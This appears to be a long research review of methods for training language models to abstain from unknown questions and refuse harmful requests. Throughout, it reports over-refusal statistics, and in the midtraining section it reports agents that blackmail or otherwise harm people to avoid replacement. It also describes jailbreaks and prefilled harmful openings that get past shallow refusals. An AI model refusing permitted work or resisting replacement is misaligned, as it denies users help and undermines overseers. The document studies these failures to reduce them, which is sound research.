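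This is good evidence that a model can learn to give an arbitrary response to unfamiliar questions. But it doesn't show whether unfamiliarity is the property the training targets or only a cue for it. Kang and colleagues measured how unfamiliar a question was by how badly the original model answered it, so their unfamiliar questions are, almost by definition, ones the model would get wrong. Separating the two requires questions about familiar subjects that the model gets wrong.

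### Two kinds of wrong answer

A model may give Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace, when the answer is Honolulu, because "Barack Obama" and "Chicago" often occur together in training text. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) calls this an *associated* error, because the model draws on something it has learned about the subject. An *unassociated* error depends little on what the model has learned about the subject, as when a model that has learned nothing about Brenda Johnston gives her birthplace as Portland.

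The researchers asked models about the parents, spouses and birth dates of people in Wikidata, a public database. To classify the wrong answers, they blocked the model's attention to the person's name and measured how much its predictions changed. If the change was larger than the average for correct answers, they called the error "associated". Llama 3 8B gave 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones. The boundary is somewhat arbitrary, since some correct answers must also fall below that average.

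Cheang and colleagues then fine-tuned the model to refuse one kind of error. In each training set, they replaced 1,000 wrong answers with refusals and left 1,000 correct answers unchanged. After training on unassociated errors, the model refused 82% of new unassociated errors but only 28% of associated ones. It also refused 29.5% of the questions it had originally answered correctly. With 200 test questions of each kind, the model was no more likely to refuse a question about a familiar subject when its answer would be wrong than when it would be right.

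An associated error is one of the two cases in which the hypotheses predict different behavior. If the target property is that the model would answer wrongly, it is present here, but unfamiliarity is absent. The cue hypothesis therefore predicts that the model will answer instead of refusing, which is what usually happened. If the cue is unfamiliarity, the 59 refused correct answers should mostly concern obscure people. Sorting them by the popularity of their subjects would test this.

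A model trained to refuse on associated errors did poorly even on new errors of that kind, refusing only 33% of them and 23.5% of unassociated errors. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the hidden states. At layer 25, the states just before the answer had an average cosine similarity of about 0.5 among unassociated errors, but only about 0.2 among associated errors and among correct answers. Unassociated errors therefore form a cluster that a model can learn to refuse, while associated errors are scattered among the correct answers and give the model little to generalise from.

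Probes had the same difficulty. The best probe scored 0.93 at telling unassociated errors from correct answers, but only 0.69 for associated errors, measured by area under the ROC curve (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect separation). The disconnection hypothesis requires the model to represent its mistake and then fail to act on it. This is less plausible here, because a probe trained specifically to find associated errors could barely do so. A more complex classifier, or one that reads other parts of the network, might detect them better.

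The 82% result is a reasonable success if developers want the model to abstain when it has learned nothing relevant about the subject. But if they want it to abstain when it would be wrong, the training misses the errors that are hardest for users to notice, and it misses more of them on popular subjects. Associated errors made up about 1% of Llama 3's wrong answers about the people with the fewest Wikipedia page views, compared with about 29% for those with the most.

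The study covers only four kinds of fact about people and two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters. Its brief fine-tuning run on 2,000 examples may also understate what a model could learn from more associated errors.

### Similar questions with opposite labels

Sorting questions by correctness causes a second problem with questions that the model half knows. When two of these questions have similar hidden states but the model happens to get one right and the other wrong, training teaches it to answer the first and say "I don't know" to the second. Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2024) call this *static conflict* in *Utilize the Flow before Stepping into the Same River Twice*.

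Suppose a model can't distinguish ten questions from one another and gets six of them right. Its training data then contains six answers and four refusals, and it does best by giving "I don't know" a probability of 0.4 on all ten. If it splits the remaining 0.6 evenly between two possible answers, at 0.3 each, "I don't know" becomes the most likely response, and the model abstains on questions it would often have got right.

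Zhu and colleagues measured the conflict by comparing each "I don't know" example with all the answered ones and counting how often the closest match had a cosine similarity above a threshold. They found many such pairs even at a threshold of 0.97. But questions in the same format can have similar hidden states even when their topics differ, so a similarity of 0.97 may not be as high as it sounds. The training sets also contained four refusals for every answer, which could cause over-refusal without any conflict.

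CRaFT selects training examples by the model's certainty as well as its correctness. It keeps the questions the model answered correctly with the most certainty and those it answered wrongly with the least. It also addresses *dynamic conflict*, which arises because fine-tuning can teach the model to answer a question still labelled "I don't know". CRaFT uses a trial run of fine-tuning to find questions on which the model is improving, and removes them from the set labelled "I don't know". In one trial on MMLU, the model improved on 69% of the questions it had initially done badly on.

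The results below are for Llama 3 8B. The researchers trained one version on MMLU and tested it on MMLU and on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. They trained another on TriviaQA and tested it on TriviaQA and on Natural Questions, a set of questions taken from search queries.

| Test | Original model: correct / wrong | Plain refusal training: correct / wrong | CRaFT: correct / wrong | Score: plain / CRaFT |
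|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 66.8% / 33.1% | 63.9% / 21.6% | 53.3% / 9.6% | 20.4 / 34.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | 80.6% / 19.5% | 79.4% / 16.2% | 74.1% / 12.7% | 12.2 / 21.4 |
| TriviaQA | 66.8% / 33.2% | 45.4% / 13.2% | 43.5% / 10.9% | 18.8 / 21.5 |
| Natural Questions | 40.3% / 59.7% | 17.2% / 25.6% | 19.0% / 27.5% | −0.1 / 0.4 |

The score in the last column is Zhu and colleagues' own. They define it geometrically, but it comes to

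c − w × (c₀ / w₀)

where c and w are the percentages of correct and wrong answers after training, and c₀ and w₀ are the percentages before. A model that refuses questions at random loses the same proportion of both, so it scores zero. A positive score therefore means that the refusals fall disproportionately on questions the model would get wrong, which a plain refusal rate can't show.

By this measure, what the model learned from MMLU carried over to ARC-Challenge, another multiple-choice test, but what it learned from TriviaQA brought no overall benefit on Natural Questions. Ordinary fine-tuning on TriviaQA, without refusals, also hurt performance on Natural Questions, with 21.0% of answers correct and 48.5% wrong. Compared with that model, the one with plain refusal training gave 22.9 points fewer wrong answers and only 3.8 points fewer correct ones. It seems that some selectivity carried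 over but the damage from fine-tuning cancelled it out.

CRaFT, which Zhu and colleagues present as a remedy for over-refusal, produced fewer correct answers than plain refusal training in seven of eight comparisons across the two models they tested. Its advantage is that it gives fewer wrong answers. Because its certainty filter keeps only the least certain mistakes as refused examples, it tends to leave out confident errors, so the model gets less practice in refusing the questions that Cheang and colleagues found hardest.

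### Dropping the examples near the boundary

An, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Purging the Gray Zone*, use hidden states to choose the examples. They train a probe to separate questions that the model answers correctly from those it gets wrong. The probe divides the space of hidden states with a flat boundary, and the signed distance of a hidden state x from it is

d(x) = (w·x + b) / |w|

where w and b are the probe's learned weights and offset. Near the boundary the two groups overlap heavily. An and colleagues argue that this "gray zone" is full of lucky guesses and answers marked wrong because of their format, so they keep only the quarter of examples farthest from the boundary. The probe also supplies the labels. The model learns to answer the questions on the "known" side and to say "I don't know" to those on the other.

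The main score combines how well a model answers questions it originally got right with how well it abstains on those it got wrong. For Llama 3 8B, the score rose from 74.4 with R-Tuning to 77.1 with the full method on TriviaQA, the source of the training data, and from 58.7 to 64.0 on Natural Questions. Using the probe's labels without dropping any examples gave 75.7 and 62.5, so the labels accounted for much of the improvement. For Qwen3 8B on TriviaQA, though, the labels alone lowered the score from 75.0 to 73.3, and also dropping the ambiguous examples raised it to 77.6.

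The gains are modest but appear on both models and all four test sets. They don't show that the models have come closer to recognising their own mistakes, because a cleaner boundary can still separate questions by the wrong property. If the probe mainly detects familiarity, as Cheang and colleagues' results suggest it might, it will label a question about a famous person "known" even when the model's answer is confident and wrong. The training data will then never pair such a question with "I don't know", however carefully the researchers clean it.

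### From unanswerable maths to other questions

Other researchers train on questions that have no answer, so they don't have to find out what the model knows. *AbstentionBench* had linked reasoning training to less abstention. Shi, Zhao and Song (2025), in *The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning*, found that models also abstained less after reinforcement learning on maths problems, and tried to reverse the effect. They used OpenAI's o3-mini to make competition problems unsolvable, for example by deleting a necessary detail or adding an impossible condition. In a sample they checked by hand, about 87% of the altered problems were unanswerable. They replaced 10% of the training problems with altered ones and rewarded the model for replying "I don't know" to them.

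Qwen2.5 7B's refusal rate on unanswerable word problems written by people rose from 1% to 81%, while its accuracy on five sets of ordinary maths problems fell by at most 8 points. If the model had simply become more likely to refuse any maths problem, its accuracy would have fallen much more. The smallest model in the study, with 1.5 billion parameters, hardly improved on the altered problems until they made up 30% of the training data.

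More surprisingly, although its training contained only maths, Qwen2.5 7B refused 94% of factual questions such as where all aliens are located, up from 1%. Shi and colleagues conclude that the models had learned to recognise the limits of their knowledge rather than surface features. But the test shows only a higher refusal rate, because all 1,032 factual questions were unanswerable, and a model that solved calculations and refused everything else would have scored 100%.

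The reward also mixes two kinds of not knowing. Let q be the model's estimate that a problem is unanswerable, and p its chance of solving the problem if it isn't. Refusing earns a point only on unanswerable problems, so its expected reward is q. Answering earns (1 − q)p. Refusing is the better choice when

q > (1 − q)p

If the model would solve an answerable version nine times out of ten, it should refuse only when q, the probability that the problem is unanswerable, exceeds about 0.47. The threshold falls to about 0.09 if it would solve that version one time in ten. The reward thus encourages the model to treat difficult problems as unanswerable, the same confusion that Ling and colleagues suspected in models that chose "Unknown" too often.

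In *Abstain-R1*, Liang, Zhai and Kang (2026) changed the reward so that a model loses a point for saying "I don't know" to an answerable question but loses nothing for a wrong answer. This teaches the model to recognise unanswerable questions and discourages needless refusals, but when the model is sure a question has an answer, it scores better by guessing than by admitting it doesn't know.

Liang and colleagues first fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 4,600 examples with written reasoning, then applied reinforcement learning with the altered maths problems. For unanswerable questions, the model earned 0.3 points for refusing and another 0.7 for correctly explaining what was missing. They tested it on their own Abstain-Test, built mostly from the same sources as the fine-tuning examples, and on two benchmarks not used in training.

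| Test | Unanswerable questions refused: before / after | Answerable questions refused: before / after |
|---|---|---|
| Abstain-Test | 9.4% / 68.1% | 18.8% / 20.4% |
| Abstain-QA | 30.0% / 40.1% | 15.3% / 16.8% |
| SelfAware | 82.3% / 91.4% | no answerable questions used |

The Abstain-QA result is better evidence of wider generalisation than the jump to 94% in Shi and colleagues' study, although it is much smaller. Refusals rose by 10.1 points on questions the model should refuse and by 1.5 points on questions it should answer. The SelfAware result has the same weakness as the earlier factual test, which used the same benchmark.

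When Liang and colleagues removed the reward's penalty for needless refusals, the model became more ready to refuse in general. On Abstain-Test, it refused 82.4% of unanswerable questions and 36.2% of answerable ones, up 14.3 and 15.8 points from the standard version. The increase was therefore no larger for the questions it should have refused.

Even with the penalty in place, the model was less accurate on answerable questions when it was also trained to refuse. The full method gave 57.2% accuracy on these questions, compared with 67.5% for training without unanswerable ones. Liang and colleagues can still say that answering didn't suffer, because the original model's accuracy was 48.8%.

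A model that only reacts to odd wording is less likely to pass a test that also asks it to explain its refusals. In Abstain-Test, the model correctly identified what was missing in 81% of its refusals, as judged by another language model. This doesn't prove that the refusals depend on finding the gap, because a model can evidently learn to refuse the right questions without learning to say what is wrong with them. When trained with reinforcement learning alone, without the initial fine-tuning, the model refused 65.1% of the unanswerable questions, nearly as many as with the full method, and only 12.5% of the answerable ones. But it gave a correct explanation for just 8.5% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 55.1% for the full method.

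### What happens without the instruction

Shi and colleagues added an instruction to every question in their dataset, telling the model to reply "I don't know" if it didn't know the answer. An experiment in *Enhancing Reliability across Short and Long-Form QA via Reinforcement Learning*, by Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025), suggests that this instruction may matter a lot.

In their main experiments, Wang and colleagues gave a model 1 point for a correct answer, 0.1 for saying it didn't know, and 0 for a wrong answer. Qwen3 4B learned to abstain somewhat selectively. On SimpleQA, a set of hard factual questions, the share of wrong answers fell by about four-fifths, from 70.6% to 13.0%, while the share of correct ones fell by a third, from 2.7% to 1.8%. The model also learned to abstain before it learned to answer better. In a similar run with another model, MiMo 7B, wrong answers on TriviaQA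 dropped sharply within the first 40 steps, and most of the gain in accuracy came later.

In a separate test, half of the training prompts included an instruction to answer "I don't know" to unanswerable questions. When the researchers left the instruction out of all the test prompts, the model's accuracy on unanswerable questions fell to zero. They conclude that the ability to refuse depends on the instruction, and recommend that developers include such an instruction in the system prompt.

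If so, the model refuses only when the instruction is present, even though the instruction also accompanies answerable questions and so doesn't indicate which ones to refuse. This fits the disconnection hypothesis better than the idea that the model can't recognise unanswerable questions. Kirichenko and colleagues similarly found that a system prompt describing when to abstain brought out an ability that models didn't use by default.

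Another, more mundane explanation is that reinforcement learning can only strengthen responses the model already produces occasionally. If the model never answered "I don't know" to prompts without the instruction, it was never rewarded for doing so and could not learn to refuse from those prompts. Supervised fine-tuning would avoid this problem because its training examples already contain refusals. Wang and colleagues describe the experiment only briefly and give no results by model, so it's hard to know how general the effect is. Still, the gains from training on unanswerable maths might shrink or vanish when users ask questions without such an instruction.

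### Learning which answers to give

Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues (2026), in *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?*, return to questions that have answers and ask whether a model can learn how sure it needs to be. They gave Qwen3 14B a confidence threshold τ with each question. A correct answer earns 1 − τ, a wrong one loses τ, and abstaining earns nothing. If the chance of being right is p, the expected reward for answering is

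p(1 − τ) − (1 − p)τ = p − τ

so the model should answer only when p is greater than τ. Unlike the reward for unanswerable maths, this one directly targets the probability of a wrong answer.

Four versions of reinforcement learning with such rewards, each run three times, brought no consistent improvement. The training used only 504 questions, so these results don't show that the approach can't work. Leaving the answering model unchanged and training a separate selector did help. The selector is a modified copy of the model that judges whether a proposed answer is correct. The researchers compared the selector with a simpler filter based on the original model's confidence in its answer.

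On TriviaQA, the selector let through answers to 30.9% of the questions, compared with 20.2% for the filter, and the error rate among those answers fell from 23.0% to 14.5%. Both let through wrong answers to about 4.5% of all questions, while the share answered correctly rose from about 15.6% to 26.4%. The selector must have become better at telling right answers from wrong ones, at least on questions like those in its training data, because a system that was only less cautious would also have let through more errors.

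The selector did worse on questions from a different source. On NQ-Open, a version of Natural Questions, it still beat the confidence filter, but its average score was below zero, which is what it would have scored by never answering.

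## Training models to reason about why they should refuse

In most of the experiments so far, the training examples showed which requests to refuse but not why, so the model could learn the wrong rule. An obvious response is to teach it the reasons as well.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, showed that stated reasons can determine what a model learns from ambiguous examples. They first trained one copy of Llama 3.1 8B on documents that explained certain cheese preferences, such as cream cheese over Brie, by a liking for affordable things. They trained a second copy on documents that explained the same preferences by a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical chats expressing these preferences. Afterwards, the first copy preferred cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, while the second favoured pro-American positions on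 political and cultural questions. The documents had a weaker effect without the cheese chats.

The researchers then tested the method on AI agents that discover they may be replaced and can prevent it by doing harm. Qwen2.5 32B acted harmfully in 68% of these tests. Fine-tuning on good responses with written reasoning reduced this to 48%, and training on explanatory documents before fine-tuning reduced it to 5%. On a second model, Qwen3 32B, reasoning examples alone did about as well when there was enough fine-tuning data. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) applied a similar idea to Anthropic's own models. According to an outside summary, Clauday's *Anthropic Says Teaching Why Beats Teaching What*, training on good responses cut blackmail in one test from 22% to 15%, and adding ethical deliberation to the same responses cut it to 3%.

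None of these tests concerns refusals of harmful requests, but they make it plausible that reasons could help there too.

### Teaching the written policy

OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) introduced the method that the company used for o1, its first reasoning model. OpenAI argued that ordinary safety training makes a model work out the policy backwards from labelled examples, and then leaves it no time to think before it answers. Deliberative alignment addresses both problems:

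1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, without any safety data.
2. For each safety-related request, it puts the relevant part of its written policy in the system prompt. The model reasons about the policy and answers.
3. A judge model with access to the policy filters out poor responses.
4. OpenAI removes the policy from the prompts and fine-tunes the model on the requests, reasoning and answers. The model now has to recall the policy for itself.
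5. In a final stage of reinforcement learning, the judge scores new responses against the policy.

OpenAI reported that o1 made fewer errors of both kinds than GPT-4o and other leading models of the time. OpenAI measured missed refusals with jailbreaks from StrongREJECT, a set of harmful requests, and over-refusals with XSTest. It also reported that o1 generalised strongly to situations unlike those in training. In a published example, a user encoded a request for help in avoiding the police. The model decoded the request, recognised the trick, worked through the policy and refused.

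The result was promising, but o1 differed from GPT-4o in much more than its safety training, so the comparison can't show how much the policy contributed. The two tests were also unrelated to each other, so a model could do well on both by refusing whatever looks like a jailbreak.

### Scoring the response instead of the request

OpenAI later found a weakness in o3, which it had also trained with deliberative alignment. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), o3 received two requests for the same technical details about setting off a pyrotechnic material. It answered the more neutrally worded one in full and refused the other. In the published excerpts of its reasoning, o3 discusses the weapons policy before refusing, but treats the request it answered as an engineering problem. The wording seems to have determined whether the model considered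 the policy at all.

Safe-completion training changes what the model has to judge. In supervised fine-tuning, it learns to choose between a direct answer, general guidance without dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each response earns

r = h × s

where h is its helpfulness and s its compliance with the safety policy, both between 0 and 1. Suppose a request is dangerous to answer in full. A complete answer might have h = 1 and s = 0, and so earn nothing. A bare refusal might have h = 0.1 and s = 1, for a reward of 0.1, while a refusal with useful alternatives might earn 0.5. If the request is harmless, a full answer earns 1 and a bare refusal still earns only 0.1.

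The model no longer has to guess what an ambiguous user intends, but it must judge which details would make harm easier, and it could learn cues for that too. Clear intent still matters, since under the policy the model should refuse a user who announces a plan to hurt someone, even if the information is general.

Yuan and colleagues compared two versions of a model similar to o4-mini that differed only in their safety training. One was trained to refuse, and the other received safe-completion training. On about 9,000 safety-related prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion version responded more safely to ambiguous prompts, which have both legitimate and harmful uses, and about as safely to clearly harmless or malicious ones. In a separate comparison on 2,000 prompts, human reviewers rated 90% of its responses safe, against 87% for the version trained to refuse. They found the safe-completion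 version more helpful in 53% of cases and the other version more helpful in 30%. GPT-5, which OpenAI trained with the safe-completion method, was safer than o3 by 9 points on ambiguous prompts and 10 on malicious ones, though those two models differ in many other ways.

The helpfulness results are limited evidence about over-refusal. The automatic judge scored the helpfulness only of responses already judged safe, on a scale from 1 (a bare refusal) to 4. In the controlled comparison, the score rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones. Much of the gain therefore came from more useful refusals, not from answering questions the older version had wrongly refused.

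Some later work keeps the line between refusing and answering. *ALTSTEER* (2026), for example, tries to make responses on the refusal side of that line more constructive.

### Explaining the safe and unsafe readings

*FalseReject* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2025) addresses over-refusal with 16,000 prompts that sound harmful but aren't. One language model wrote the prompts and another challenged them. The researchers kept a prompt only if at least one of several test models refused it and a further model judged it harmless. People also checked the 1,100 prompts in the test set.

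Each training response first distinguishes safe and unsafe readings of the request, then answers the safe one in detail, explains the concerns about the unsafe one, and ends with a caution. Versions for reasoning models also include a long passage of thinking. Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned base models on 12,000 general examples, with or without 1,300 of these training responses. The general examples came from either Tulu 3, a broad collection of instructions, or OpenThoughts, a collection of worked reasoning.

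| Model and general data | Harmful requests handled safely (SORRY-Bench): without / with FalseReject | Harmless requests not refused (OR-Bench): without / with | Harmless requests not refused (FalseReject): without / with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, Tulu 3 | 94.67% / 95.56% | 44.58% / 64.67% | 57.37% / 98.82% |
| Qwen2.5 7B, Tulu 3 | 91.78% / 94.67% | 53.30% / 77.48% | 65.54% / 99.24% |
| Llama 3 8B, OpenThoughts | 32.89% / 97.78% | 98.33% / 100% | 97.30% / 100% |
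| Qwen2.5 7B, OpenThoughts | 44.44% / 96.67% | 97.80% / 99.85% | 96.71% / 100% |

Both kinds of error fell in every row. The Tulu 3 models improved much less on OR-Bench than on FalseReject's own test, which suggests that part of the gain was specific to prompts written like FalseReject's.

The scoring is a bigger problem because any reply that engages with the request and avoids harmful content counts as a success, whether the request is harmful or harmless. The training examples teach this kind of reply. A model could score 100% in all three columns by giving a careful, two-sided reply to everything sensitive, without distinguishing harmful requests from harmless ones.

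In the OpenThoughts rows, adding FalseReject, which contains only harmless prompts, raised Llama 3's safe handling of harmful prompts from 32.89% to 97.78%. The model probably learned to use the cautious format for anything that sounds sensitive. Developers may be happy with that, but it isn't evidence that the model learned which requests are harmful.

### The reason without the stock phrase

Most refusals begin with a stock sentence such as "Sorry, I can't help with that", followed by an explanation. Kim and Kim, who moved that sentence in the experiment described earlier, also tried removing it. The results below are for Llama 3.1 8B, fine-tuned each time on the same 256 harmful requests.

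| Training response to harmful requests | Harmless XSTest questions answered | Harmful requests answered: AdvBench / MaliciousInstruct |
|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal and reason | 39% | 2% / 2% |
| Stock refusal only | 48% | 3% / 2% |
| Reason only | 71% | 2% / 6% |
| Reason only, in general terms | 66% | 3% / 2% |
| Reason only, naming the requested act | 80% | 4% / 5% |

Over-refusals fell sharply, but the model gave a few more harmful answers. Specific reasons also worked better than general ones, which is what we would expect if the model learned from the content of the reasons.

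But part of the benefit came from removing a fixed opening. When Kim and Kim began every reason with "Thank you for asking!", the model answered only 44% of the harmless questions, although the phrase has nothing to do with refusing. Using fifteen different refusal sentences instead of one raised the figure from 39% to 55%. General reasons resemble one another more than specific ones do, so variety could also explain some of the difference in their results.

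In another version, the researchers added the stock refusal only to requests containing a chosen word, about 51 of the 256. The model then answered fewer harmless questions containing that word. For "shoot", the share it answered fell from 88% to 72%, while it stayed at 88% or 90% when the refusals were attached to any of the other four words. For "money", the share fell from 60% to 36%, but it also fell to 42% when the refusals were attached to any of the other words, a difference of three questions out of 50.

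### What would count as learning the concept

If a model has learned the intended concept, it should make fewer missed refusals and fewer over-refusals on new matched pairs of harmful and harmless requests. The pairs have to be new because a model can memorise how to reason about familiar kinds of request. The scoring should also separate full answers from hedged ones, or a model could pass by hedging on both requests in each pair.

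A standard measure from signal detection theory helps to separate discrimination from a general readiness to refuse:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

Here H is the share of harmful requests the model refuses, F is the share of harmless requests it refuses, and z converts each share to a position on a normal curve. If the model's signal for harm is normally distributed with the same spread for harmful and harmless requests, moving the refusal threshold doesn't change d′.

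Ri, Panigrahi and Arora (2026), in *Do Thinking Tokens Help with Safety?*, came close to the right test. They applied six published methods of safety training to four open reasoning models and measured both errors on difficult prompts, though not on matched pairs. Each method trains the model on safety reasoning or rewards it for such reasoning. The results for two of the models were:

| Added training | Qwen3 8B: harmful answered / harmless refused | GPT-OSS-20B: harmful answered / harmless refused |
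|---|---|---|
| None | 86.9% / 6.0% | 26.5% / 44.9% |
| STAR-1 | 41.0% / 45.5% | 71.7% / 14.8% |
| SafeKey | 56.3% / 28.0% | 71.0% / 19.4% |
| R1-ACT | 57.0% / 37.8% | 54.6% / 46.7% |
| ThinkSafe | 30.9% / 44.6% | 18.8% / 52.3% |
| RAPO | 34.7% / 35.0% | 44.0% / 67.5% |
| STAIR | 53.8% / 45.3% | 26.4% / 68.6% |

None of the 24 combinations of model and method reduced both errors, but the methods still differed. For Qwen3, d′ was 0.43 before the extra training, 0.34 after STAR-1 and 0.78 after RAPO, so RAPO may have improved discrimination as well as raising the refusal rate. After RAPO, however, GPT-OSS-20B refused harmless prompts more often than harmful ones.

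Transfer was also weak in other tests. According to *Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026), STAR-1 raised over-refusal on XSTest from 1.6% to 36.4% in a 7-billion-parameter model. The model refused every harmful request stated directly in a long text, but refused less reliably when it had to infer the harmful aim from scattered pieces. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) found that R2D, one of several defences it compared, let through 16.3% of attacks on StrongREJECT but 65.0% on WildJailbreak, a different collection of altered requests.

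These are mostly small models and academic methods. The exception is GPT-OSS-20B, which OpenAI trained with deliberative alignment. On hard prompts, without further training, it still answered about a quarter of the harmful ones and refused nearly half of the harmless ones.

### Does the written reasoning decide the outcome?

A model could react to a cue, decide to refuse, and then write a policy argument to justify the refusal. Ri and colleagues looked for signs of this by training a probe on the hidden state at the first token of the reasoning. The probe predicted whether the model would refuse with an area under the ROC curve between 0.84 and 0.95, while the text of that token predicted almost nothing. This doesn't prove that the model had already decided, because when a request is obviously harmful, the outcome of careful reasoning is also predictable from the start.

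Their other results are harder to dismiss. When they fixed the first fifth of the reasoning, different continuations nearly always led to the same outcome. Between 15% and 34% of the reasoning texts switched at some point between leaning towards refusal and leaning towards an answer, but 71% to 92% of these switches had no significant effect on the response. Allowing the models to reason at all changed the usual outcome for at most 30% of prompts, and no model improved on both kinds of error. Three models answered more often, while GPT-OSS-20B refused more often.

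In *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025) found that the reasoning does affect the outcome. They generated five reasoning texts for each of 1,946 prompts and five responses from each text. Responses to the same prompt varied much less when they followed the same reasoning. This is compatible with Ri and colleagues' results if the opening of the reasoning usually determines both the rest of the reasoning and the outcome.

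For DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, which learned to reason by imitating a larger model, the first sentence of the reasoning was sometimes enough to determine whether the model complied with a harmful request. Yamaguchi and colleagues started its reasoning about one such request with different sentences that meant almost the same thing, and scored compliance from 0 to 1. Over 15 continuations, one opening gave an average of 0.98 and another gave 0. The sentences had broadly similar effects on a second model that had imitated the same teacher. Here the written reasoning drives the refusal through its phrasing rather than any judgement about harm, so wording in the reasoning can act as a cue, as wording in the request can.

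On a sample of prompts where the outcome depended on the reasoning, GPT-OSS-20B settled on an outcome more gradually than the distilled model did. Deliberative alignment may have taught it to use its reasoning more fully, but GPT-OSS-20B is also larger and was trained with reinforcement learning, so the comparison can't identify the cause.

Imitating a stronger model's reasoning may be a weak way for a small model to learn to reason about refusals. In *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains*, Pathmanathan and Huang (2026) trained small models on policy-based reasoning written by stronger ones. The small models learned the style of the reasoning, but their unsafe answers often still came with safety reasoning. When the small models tried the requests they had failed on eight more times, more than half of the new answers were safe for many of those requests. The trained models'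 hidden states were also closer to those of the original models when the response was unsafe, which suggests that the old behaviour had survived the training.

The amount of reasoning seems to matter little. *How Should We Enhance the Safety of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) found that training on short or templated reasoning made models about as safe as training on longer reasoning. The longer reasoning covered more interpretations of the user's intent but rarely led to a different verdict. Training without any reasoning either failed to improve safety or made the model worse at reasoning in general.

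## How far into a response safety training reaches

A model tends to open its refusals with the same few phrases. On a set of 330 harmful requests, the chat version of Llama 2 7B opened with one of two stock phrases 96.1% of the time, and a safety-trained Gemma 7B opened with "I am unable" 96.7% of the time. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) argued in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* that safety training changes little beyond these openings, and called this *shallow safety alignment*.

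Safety training may not need to teach a model much more than how to begin a refusal. The base version of Llama 2, which has had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When Qi and colleagues started its responses with a refusal phrase, that figure fell to between 2.1% and 16.4%, depending on the phrase. The base model had already learned in pretraining that text that begins with a refusal rarely goes on to give the help.

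The pattern has exceptions. *Trained on Harm, Still Refusing* (2026) reports that in code generation tests, nine out of ten requests with an initial refusal probability between 0.3 and 0.6 got a response that began as a refusal and then turned harmful.

### Comparing two models token by token

To find where safety training had changed the models, Qi and colleagues compared each chat model with its base model at every position in a response. They used the *KL divergence*, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. At position k it is

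D(k) = Σᵥ p(v) log [p(v) / q(v)]

where v runs over all possible next tokens. p(v) is the probability that the safety-trained model gives to v after the request and the first k − 1 tokens of the response, and q(v) is the base model's probability for the same token. If the two models make identical predictions, D(k) is zero.

Suppose the base model starts a response with a refusal word 20% of the time and the trained model does so 95% of the time. If we treat all other words as a single alternative and use natural logarithms, the KL divergence is 0.95 ln(0.95/0.20) + 0.05 ln(0.05/0.80), or about 1.34. If the base model would begin a refusal at some later position 4% of the time and the trained model 5%, the divergence there is only about 0.001.

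The researchers measured the divergence along harmful answers that a jailbroken version of GPT-3.5 Turbo had written to the 330 requests. For both Llama and Gemma, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later. Once a harmful answer was under way, the chat models continued it much as the base models would have.

Such a model can still look safe in ordinary tests. The probability of a harmful answer h₁, h₂, … to a request x is

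P(h₁ | x) × P(h₂, h₃, … | x, h₁)

If training makes the opening of a harmful answer very unlikely, the whole answer becomes very unlikely, even if the model is just as likely as before to continue from that opening. This protection is weaker when something other than the model supplies the opening. When a response already contained the beginning of a harmful answer, Llama 2's chat version went on to produce harmful content in 42% to 57% of cases.

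The divergence partly reflects instruction training, as in Jain and colleagues' comparison of chat and pretrained models. Qi and colleagues tested the role of how responses begin more directly. Further training on harmful examples raised Llama 2's rate of harmful answers from 1.5% to 88.9%. The rate rose to only 4.6% when they repeated the training with a penalty that discouraged changes to the model's predictions, most strongly over the first five tokens. Much of the model's safety therefore depended on how it began its responses.

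### Why the opening changes most

Qi and colleagues point to the training data to explain why safety training mostly affects the start of a response. People who write example refusals don't start with half a harmful answer and then decline. In reinforcement learning, a model that always opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful continuation, so there is little to penalise.

Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, add an explanation based on the size of the training signal, which is smaller for tokens the model already predicts well. In supervised fine-tuning, the loss on a token with probability p is −log p, and its gradient with respect to the token's score (the number the model converts into a probability) is −(1 − p). If the base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.05, the signal has a size of 0.95.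 If it gives a later word a probability of 0.99, because the rest of the sentence is predictable, the signal has a size of only 0.01. Lyu and colleagues prove a result of this kind for both supervised fine-tuning and DPO.

The proof assumes that later tokens are almost certain, but in the two Llama models measured, the average probability of these tokens rose sharply after the opening and then levelled off at around 0.5. At that probability, the signal is still half its maximum size. The argument therefore explains why the opening changes more than the rest, but not why the rest should hardly change. *Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) also finds a stronger signal at early positions, partly because early tokens affect every later prediction.

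### Teaching a model to stop part-way

As a remedy, Qi and colleagues trained a model on responses that begin harmfully and then turn to a refusal. They used 256 harmful requests, each paired with a harmful answer and a refusal. They trained the model to refuse from the start half the time, and after 1 to 100 tokens of the harmful answer the other half. They also trained it to reproduce its original answers to ordinary requests.

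The divergence from the base model then rose at later positions too. The share of responses with a harmful beginning that continued harmfully fell from between 42% and 57% to between 2.8% and 4.5%. The model also became more resistant to jailbreaks that altered the request instead of the response. Its win rate against an older model in a comparison of general helpfulness fell from 51.8% to 49.5%.

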